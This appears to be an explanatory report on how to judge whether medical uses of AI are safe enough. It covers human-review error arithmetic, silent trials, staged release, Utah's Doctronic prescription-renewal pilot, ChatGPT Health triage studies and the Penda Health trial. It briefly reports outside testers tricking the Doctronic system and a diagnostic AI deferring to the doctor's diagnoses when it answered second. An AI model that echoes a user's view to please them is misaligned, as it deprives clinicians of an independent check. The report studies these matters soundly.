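Human review stops an error only if somebody checks the output and also notices what is wrong with it. Suppose a share *e* of outputs contains a consequential error, people check a share *v* of outputs, and they catch a share *d* of the errors in what they check. They then stop a share *vd* of all the errors, and the share of outputs that goes out with an error is:

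*e*(1 − *vd*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that *e* is 5%, *v* is 70% and *d* is 80%. Of 10,000 letters, 500 are faulty. Doctors check 350 of those and catch 280. The remaining 220, or 2.2% of all letters, reach patients. Of these, 150 were never checked by a doctor and 70 were checked by a doctor who missed the fault.

Whether 2.2% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Suppose doctors who write their own letters make a consequential error in 3% of them. With the AI system, patients would then receive 80 fewer faulty letters in every 10,000, but this advantage would disappear if doctors checked fewer than half of its drafts. The table shows how the answer changes, with *e* and *d* held constant.

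| Share of AI letters checked | What happens without AI | Faulty AI letters per 10,000 | Patients let down without AI, per 10,000 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Doctors write the letters | 220 | 300 | AI |
| 50% | Doctors write the letters | 300 | 300 | Neither |
| 40% | Doctors write the letters | 340 | 300 | Doctors |
| None | Doctors write the letters | 500 | 300 | Doctors |
| None | Nobody writes a letter | 500 | 600 | AI |

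The last row assumes that 600 in 10,000 patients would take a medicine wrongly without a letter, and that a correct letter would prevent this. Even if every faulty letter misled its reader, fewer patients would take their medicines wrongly with unchecked AI letters than with no letters. The answer could change again if following a wrong instruction were much more dangerous than guessing. A clinic whose doctors have any time to spare should still use it to check the letters, since checking would reduce the number of faulty ones from 500 to 220.

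The formula's result is reliable only if the figures in it are accurate. The figure *v* is the share of *faulty* outputs that somebody checks, not the share of all outputs. Doctors in a hurry may skip the longest drafts, which are often for patients with many medicines and so are the most likely to contain a mistake. In that case, a clinic that checks 70% of its letters might check only half of the faulty ones.

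Checking also takes time. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write a letter and three to check an AI draft, writing 10,000 letters takes about 1,670 hours, while checking 70% of 10,000 drafts takes 350. Checking the rest would take another 150 hours and stop another 120 faulty letters, or 75 minutes for each one. That time is well spent if the typical fault is a wrong dose, but perhaps not if it is a wrong clinic phone number. If a proper check takes as long as writing the letter, the AI saves no time, and staff will be under pressure to check less carefully.

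### Severity, reversibility and detection

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose 22 of the AI's 220 faulty letters contain a dangerous mistake, compared with 9 of the doctors' 300. If the clinic counts a dangerous mistake as 20 times as bad as a minor one, the AI's letters score 638 and the doctors' score 471, so the doctors do less harm despite making more mistakes. The weight of 20 is a value judgement. The clinic should choose it before seeing the results, preferably with patients involved, because the choice can change which option looks safer. At a weight of 5, the AI's letters would have the lower score.

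How much harm an error does also depends on whether someone can notice and undo it in time. A patient who receives the wrong appointment date may ring to query it. If a letter leaves out an allergy, nobody may notice until another doctor prescribes the drug. The omission is also hard for a checker to spot because the letter still looks plausible, so *d* may be much lower for the most dangerous errors than for the rest. If checkers catch only 30% of a certain type of error, 70% get through even when doctors check every letter. Telling staff to check more will not fix this, but a second source of information, such as the pharmacy's record, might.

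*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of general-purpose models into three tiers by the harm an error could do, whether the resulting decision can be reversed, and how much independent judgement the clinician needs to use the output safely. The lowest tier holds tasks whose errors are easy to spot and correct, such as drafting teaching materials or discharge summaries. The middle tier holds work that informs a clinician's thinking, such as summarising a complicated case before a ward round. The top tier includes decisions about drug doses, ventilator settings, triage and end-of-life care, for which the framework would allow models only in research and closely governed pilots. Using a more sophisticated model does not move a task to a lower tier.

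The framework is useful for a first sort, but it rests on the consensus of six specialists and a search of literature up to January 2025. Devanand and colleagues describe it as a basis for further research rather than a guideline ready for use. Some of its placements are debatable. For example, a mistake in a discharge summary is easy to correct if someone spots it, but the family doctor who reads the summary may assume that a missing medicine was stopped deliberately. The framework also covers only the risks of using AI, so an organisation cannot use it to identify a top-tier use that would be better than the care patients now get.

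Any remaining harm grows with the scale of use. If AI makes letters so easy to write that the clinic sends 30,000 instead of 10,000, a 2.2% error rate means 660 faulty letters, more than twice the 300 that doctors wrote by hand. The extra letters may still be worth sending, but the clinic can't conclude from the lower rate that fewer patients will come to harm. A single system can also repeat one mistake, such as a misread abbreviation, in every similar case, whereas 50 doctors would make different mistakes. Once someone finds a repeated mistake, though, the clinic can trace and correct every instance. Finding problems early also limits the harm. At 200 letters a week and the same error rate, a clinic that notices a problem after one week instead of eight will have sent four or five faulty letters instead of about 35.

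### Silent trials

A hospital can estimate *e* without exposing patients to the AI's mistakes by running a silent trial. The system processes live cases as it would in normal use, but the hospital records its outputs without showing them to the staff treating the patients. Reviewers later compare the outputs with what the clinicians did and, where possible, with what happened to the patients.

The letters clinic could have the system draft a letter after every appointment for two months while doctors went on writing their own. Reviewers would then check both sets for errors without knowing which was which. This would show the clinic the error rates of the AI and of its doctors, the second of which organisations seldom know. The clinic should test the version of the system it plans to deploy, and decide beforehand what counts as a consequential error. It also needs a rule for emergencies.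 If the system flags a dangerous drug combination that the doctor has missed, someone outside the treating team should be able to see it and step in.

The trial must be large enough to show whether the AI's error rate is low enough. With 70% of letters checked and 80% of errors caught, the AI in the example does better than the doctors' 3% only if its own error rate before checking is below about 6.8%. If reviewers find 20 faulty drafts among 400, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. The clinic would need more letters to be confident that the rate is below 6.8%.

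Schools and law firms can test a system more cheaply on finished work. A school could have the system mark last year's essays and compare its marks with the final ones, and a law firm could have it review the documents from a closed case. Both must first check that they are allowed to put the material into the system. The firm should also avoid well-known cases, because the model's training data may have included the outcome.

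A silent trial cannot measure *v* or *d*, because nobody is checking the AI's work under normal pressure. It also cannot show whether doctors will start to rely on the drafts. To find out, the organisation needs a stage in which staff use the system.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the organisation gives the system more cases or more authority only after it has done well enough at the previous stage. The letters clinic might start with two doctors who check every draft, then extend the system to the whole clinic, and only then consider sending routine letters with only spot checks. In the first stage, the clinic could also put known mistakes into practice drafts to find out how many the doctors catch.

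Each stage needs conditions for stopping as well as for moving on. In the example, the AI letters are worse than the doctors' own once fewer than 50% are checked, so the clinic might pause if that share falls below 60%. It might also pause after any letter that gives a dangerous dose, or when the developer changes the model. The clinic should keep the old way of working available and name the person who can order a pause. If it sets these conditions only after something goes wrong, it will already have bought the system and grown used to it, and will find it easier to explain the problem away.

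An organisation should treat a refusal the same way. If the clinic rejects the system because too many drafts are faulty, it should record what error rate it would accept and when it will reconsider. Models improve quickly, so a ban that was sensible at first may no longer be justified later.

The person who signs the approval also needs to know what the testers knew. Hill describes "qualification attrition", in which caveats disappear as an analysis passes from analyst to summary to executive. Testers might write that the system did well on adults with up to five medicines, and the board might read only that it did well. Hill's theory has not yet been tested, but an organisation can easily guard against this problem by stating the five parts of the use and the stopping conditions in the approval itself.

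Another safeguard is to have outsiders examine the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which independent assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. The assessors then rate each stage of the work, from the reason for building the system to its monitoring in use. The researchers tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the procedure. The results were encouraging but preliminary. A small clinic could not afford such an assessment for every tool, but it could at least ask a neighbouring clinic to mark its test letters.

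### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried a staged release on real patients. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products. The office used this power to let a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, a task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), the 12-month agreement began in October 2025 and the first renewals followed in December.

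The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although its title calls it a draft. It defines the use narrowly. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the medicine is on a list of 192. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The patient uses the system with no professional present. The output has the highest level of authority because the system will eventually send renewals to the pharmacy on its own.

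A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and whether she has had any blood tests the medicine requires. It must refer complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time.

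The agreement sets out three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, called these safeguards "meaningful". They are more than most organisations have in place when they adopt AI, but the first stage covers only 250 patients across 192 medicines, an average of little more than one patient per medicine. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would produce no dangerous renewals in 250 cases about one time in 20. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a stricter design, with 250 reviews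 in each group of medicines. The agreement lists nine groups, so this would require 2,250 reviews before release.

The stopping conditions are also loose. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for moving the system to the next stage or stopping it. Doctors may also be inclined to agree with a renewal the AI has already prepared, so having some of them decide before seeing the AI's answer would test the system better.

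### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the pilot at once. Officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), saying that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was also worried about later stages. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

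The main medical objection is that the system may lack the information needed to judge whether a medicine is safe for a patient. Drug Topics (2026) published the complaint that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Nonalgorithmic summarises a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public documents showing that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, need blood tests to be safe. The system can ask whether the patient has had the test, but the patient may misremember. If the system never receives the result, the rule that refers difficult cases to a doctor cannot take it into account.

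In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the pilot with the information American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. The AI clearly has less information than a clinician who sees the patient and has a blood test done. But it may ask more questions than a busy clinic that approves a refill request without contacting the patient, though the clinic can at least open the patient's record.

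Other patients would run out of medicine without the pilot. According to Doctronic's proposal, nearly all of Utah's counties have at least some areas that are short of primary care doctors. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's Matt Pavelle says that difficulties in getting a prescription, including cost, account for about 30% of the problem Doctronic set out to solve. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that patients whom the AI turns down can have a free video visit with a doctor. The pilot could greatly help people who would otherwise go without medicine, but do rather little for those who would have seen their own doctor. Asking users would be the simplest way to find out how many belong to each group.

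### Results so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses by trying to trick the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

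Nonalgorithmic cites later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed, but if the AI completed all 13, they would be more than 2% of the requests it completed.

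Doctronic says that its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish a needless refusal, which wastes some of the patient's time, from a dangerous approval, so the other 3% could be nearly harmless or quite serious. The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence, because the company only has to report harms it becomes aware of, and a patient whose thyroid dose has been wrong for months may never connect her symptoms with a $4 renewal. Doctronic's regulatory agreement also excuses the system from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make it harder for her next doctor to find the cause of her symptoms.

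Utah has nevertheless widened the programme. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported on 5 October that new pilots would cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported that the three pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Six weeks later, Nonalgorithmic reported that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's own figures, with the help of 10 volunteer clinicians.

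## What evidence shows that a use is safe enough?

Doctronic's 97% agreement with doctors at least came from real requests for medicine. Much of the evidence on medical AI comes instead from exam questions and invented patients, because such tests are cheap and put nobody at risk. Each kind of evidence can justify some decisions but not others:

| Evidence | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
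|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Rejecting a model that lacks basic knowledge | Whether the model can apply its knowledge to a patient |
| Written cases | Fixing or rejecting a system that makes dangerous errors | How often errors occur in practice, since the testers choose the cases and supply the facts |
| Tests with real users on invented cases | Starting a closely supervised pilot | Whether people behave the same way when they are ill, busy or responsible for a patient |
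| Trials in practice | Adopting the system for similar patients, staff and settings | Rare harms, other settings and later versions of the system |

The same order would work outside medicine. A law firm could look up a model's bar exam score, test it on research questions from closed cases, watch junior lawyers use it on those questions, and then compare live cases handled with and without it. The more authority an AI output has, and the more harm an error could do, the further down the table an organisation should go before allowing the use.

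### Exam questions

Models now do very well on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) checked whether exam scores predict how well people do with a model's help. They wrote ten medical cases for members of the public to work through with one of three models, then gave the same models 236 licensing exam questions about the conditions in those cases. The exam scores were largely unrelated to the users' results. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass, but in several instances a model scored above 80% on the questions for a case, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got that case right.

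An exam question includes every fact the candidate needs and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a worried patient may leave out the most important symptom. Exam results can therefore give good reason to reject a model that does poorly, but a model that does well still needs further testing.

### Written cases: the ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues were testing how well it performed triage, which means judging the urgency of a patient's condition (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs.

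The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They gave the product each of these 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned misleading reassurance or alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. Three doctors had set the acceptable answers for each case on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half of the cases had one acceptable answer, and the others had two.

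In the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best at the middle levels of urgency. It was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and 77% of the time when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it advised 65% to seek care but sent none to an emergency department. In emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 answers, an under-triage rate of 52%.

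That figure was widely repeated. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' hospital group, Mount Sinai, reported under-triage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin told American family doctors that the product under-triaged 52% of true emergencies. Neither mentioned that the 64 answers came from only four cases. These cases described two patients, each with and without measurements. One was a 36-year-old having an asthma attack, and the other was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

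The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 answers. If they had counted all six emergencies together, the under-triage rate would have been 17%. The rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the testers chose.

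Repeating each case 16 times does not solve this problem, because race, sex and obstacles to care made no significant difference to the answers. The repetitions show how the product handles one asthma attack, but very little about how it handles others. A reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' study raised this before publication, according to the peer review file, and also objected that real patients would not write such prompts or ask for a one-letter answer.

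The study still found a fault worth fixing. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing to breathe adequately, but the product advised waiting up to two days. A developer can use one such case to decide where to look for the fault, but not to estimate how many emergencies the product would miss among its users.

### The re-analysis

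In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the result came from how the test was set up. The original prompt required the product to answer with a single letter from A to D, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers ran the basic version of the 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had an AI model rewrite the cases as a patient might put them, and a doctor checked the rewrites. All six models answered the rewritten messages in ordinary prose and, in a separate run, with a letter.

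This table shows how many answers under-triaged the four emergency cases. Two AI judges converted the prose answers to the four-level scale, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, patient's wording, prose answer | Six other models, patient's wording, letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
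| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models thus did well or badly on the same patients depending on how they had to answer. The prose answers that counted as under-triage were all put in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but many were more urgent than that. A typical answer for the ketoacidosis patient without blood tests was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions.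 Of the 48 prose answers about these emergencies, 34 included such a condition.

Whether a conditional answer is safe depends on the patient. It may serve someone with a glucose meter better than a blanket instruction to go to hospital, but someone who reads only as far as "be seen today" may wait too long. A doctor reviewed two of the prose answers to these cases and rated both as safe, but two are too few to settle whether conditional answers are safe.

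The format does not always shift results in the same direction. In a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department 0 out of 25 times when it answered with a letter and 25 out of 25 times when it answered in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores performance, but they have withdrawn that as a general claim. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for the format therefore would not correct the 52%.

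### Why ChatGPT Health is neither cleared nor condemned

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI does not offer it where they work. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it, it ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI's instructions and settings also shape its answers. Good results from six other models therefore cannot show that it is safe. The comparison even contains some evidence against its safety. Given the original prompt, the other models always sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health usually did not, so the format alone cannot explain the difference.

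However, the six models answered only the basic version of each case. On those four versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one, or 25%, which is close to the others' 17%. Across all 60 basic cases, it gave an acceptable answer to 80%, and the other models to 82%. Doctors also disagree about the right answer for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three doctors, citing guidelines, considered the patient's condition an emergency. The doctor who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought other views were also defensible, since the patient could still speak in full sentences.

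OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it continually updates the model. The criticism of the study's format is partly valid. The point about updates applies to favourable results too, since a good score from January is weak evidence about a model that OpenAI has since changed.

A fairer test would try the product itself on dozens of different emergencies and let it ask questions, which the testers would answer with replies written in advance. Doctors would then judge all of its advice. Until someone does this, a health service has no sound estimate of how often the product misses emergencies, and should not rely on it to decide who can stay away from hospital. Letting people use it to prepare for an appointment would be much less risky.

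The study's findings on suicide alerts depend less on the format or on medical judgement than its other findings do, because a banner with a crisis line either appears or does not. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case described only symptoms. When the researchers added normal blood results, it appeared in none. The answers still recommended prompt care, but users cannot rely on an alert that disappears when someone adds information that has no bearing on the danger.

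Ramaswamy and colleagues also described the alert banners as inverted, meaning that they appeared less often when the danger was greater. The evidence for this claim is weaker. According to the counts in the study's supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people who had a method in mind (17%) and in 25 of 128 answers to people who did not (20%), so it was unreliable for both groups.

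### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of emergencies in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave 112 psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies, to 15 models from eight companies. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency messages, or 5.5%. Because many of the answers concern the same emergencies, the plausible range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers counted only the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians they consulted had rated as emergencies.

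In 763 of their 786 wrong answers, the models recommended care that was too urgent. They did worst with patients who needed an assessment within a week, and classified only 20% of them correctly. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate urgency more often, which suggests that the models differ partly in their thresholds between levels of urgency.

A chatbot that misses few emergencies can therefore still overstate the urgency of many other cases. Suppose that 1,000 people write to a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency, with the rest spread evenly over the three lower levels of urgency. At the average rates in the test, the chatbot would miss about one emergency and give about 590 people more urgent advice than they need, sending at least 150 of them to emergency care. That might be acceptable to a crisis line with plenty of staff but not to a crowded emergency department.

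In the psychiatric test, the models recognised 96% of emergencies when asked for a one-sentence recommendation, slightly more than when asked for a letter. This gives some reassurance about the format, but each message contained all the relevant facts and was typically more than 550 words long. Few people in a crisis write like that, and some do not realise that they are ill. The models also reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed, so a rule that passed only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of them.

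The two studies used different patients, so these results cannot show that ChatGPT Health is worse at triage than the 15 models. In a more informative comparison, on the same cases, Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, an AI tool made for doctors, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, and all of its misses were in cases without measurements. A tool that is fairly safe for a doctor who has test results to enter can therefore be less safe for a patient at home who has none.

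### When members of the public ask the questions

Bean and colleagues, mainly at Oxford, studied how language models perform when members of the public write the messages instead of researchers. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to handle one or two of the ten cases as if at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

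When given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

In transcripts of conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. Roughly a quarter of the models' accuracy was lost while people were explaining the problem, and about half of the rest was lost between the model's answer and the person's own. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information that the model needed. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the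 other to seek emergency care.

In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real patients would do worse than the tidy cases in their study, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues pointed out that real patients can answer questions. Both effects appear in the Oxford transcripts. Of the 16 people who left something out at first, seven supplied more symptoms later, some because the model asked. The overall result was still poor, at least with those models.

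A company that wants to offer medical advice to the public needs to test its product with the public, even though using an AI model to play the patient might save money. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients got better results than real participants, and that the simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted which cases people would struggle with.

The study shows that a developer cannot assume a model will succeed with users because it performs well on its own. However, the participants were not ill, and the three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, so the study does not establish that today's chatbots fail in the same way.

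### When doctors work with AI

Doctors know which facts matter, so they might gain more. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model compared its own diagnoses with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticised both. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The others first answered using conventional resources, such as medical websites, and then consulted the AI.

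Doctors scored 75% on average with conventional resources alone. They scored 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, a gain of 6.8 points (plausible range 4.0 to 9.6), and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, a gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15). The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, so the way a tool fits into the work can matter as much as the model.

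The average includes some cases in which the AI made doctors' answers worse. When doctors assessed a case before consulting the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. The AI also seemed to follow the doctor's lead. In a sample of cases where it went second, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with 3% where it went first. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore have the AI make its diagnoses before it receives the doctor's.

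Everett and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses because the doctors worked on invented patients. Good results in such a trial would justify a supervised pilot in which the AI offers a second opinion, but not letting doctors spend less time on each patient, which the trial did not test.

### Trials in real clinics

Some of the best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor in the room. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. As the officer types, an OpenAI model reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can ignore.

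*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. These results are encouraging and come from ordinary clinics, but several of the researchers worked for Penda. Fewer errors also do not always mean healthier patients, since many minor illnesses get better whatever the treatment.

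*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured what happened to patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Doctors decided which cases counted as failures without knowing whether the patient's officer had the tool.

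Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients treated. These results show no clear benefit and make a large one unlikely.

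The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and few changes to primary care have so large an effect. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Reviewers judged the records from a sample of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this difference may reflect better writing, because the reviewers were judging what the officer had recorded. These increases in odds also look larger than the corresponding increases in the share of good records would.

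Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri, after a prompt from AI Consult, found signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. The case shows how the tool can help, and much of the benefit might not appear within a trial's 14 days of follow-up. But one case is not enough to tell how many other patients the tool helps or harms.

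### How safe was the tool?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their summary that AI assistance was safe, but warn later in the paper that the trial was too small to rule out rare, severe harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. Even so, if the tool seriously harmed one patient in 1,600, or about 60 in every 100,000, a trial of this size would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding no such case.

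An expert panel also examined 1,000 of the red alerts, which the tool gave for the most serious concerns. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, many of these decisions were probably disuse, and the tool might have helped more patients if officers had followed its advice more often.

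But officers could reject the AI's advice, which may also have protected patients from the 4%. The trial tested AI and clinical officers working together, so it doesn't support letting the same AI treat patients alone, and it doesn't show what would happen if Penda's managers required officers to obey red alerts.

A clinic like Penda's could reasonably adopt such a tool on this evidence, if it did not promise healthier patients. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system. The case is less clear for other clinics. Penda already audited its officers' work, so clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, or might be worse at catching its mistakes. The University of Birmingham, one of the researchers' institutions, adds in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions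 in real-world primary care trial* that richer countries with high standards of care need their own evaluation.

### Evidence on newer models

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and its results appeared almost a year after the last patient enrolled. By then OpenAI had released much stronger models. Those models may make fewer mistakes, but the trial cannot show how many fewer, or whether clinical officers would trust them too readily.

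Researchers have tested newer models mainly on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In 50 answers each to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 11 (22%). Comparing the 8% with ChatGPT Health's 52% can't show how much under-triage has fallen, because the questions were different. The figures show that the choice of model still matters, and that even the best of the three missed some urgent cases.

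Doctors also continue to do better with AI in written exercises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 doctors in China write treatment plans for difficult cases. On a 100-point scale of how fully a plan met experts' requirements, the doctors scored 53 unaided, 61 with a search tool and 66 with an AI system. The AI alone scored about 19 points more than the doctors who used it. Several of the researchers work for the same company as the system's developers, and the scale rewards complete plans, which may suit an AI better than a busy doctor. No patient received treatment in the study.

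Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two 2026 reviews that found clinicians diagnose better on average with AI than without it. The size of the effect varies widely, studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, and wrong advice from an AI can make doctors less accurate.

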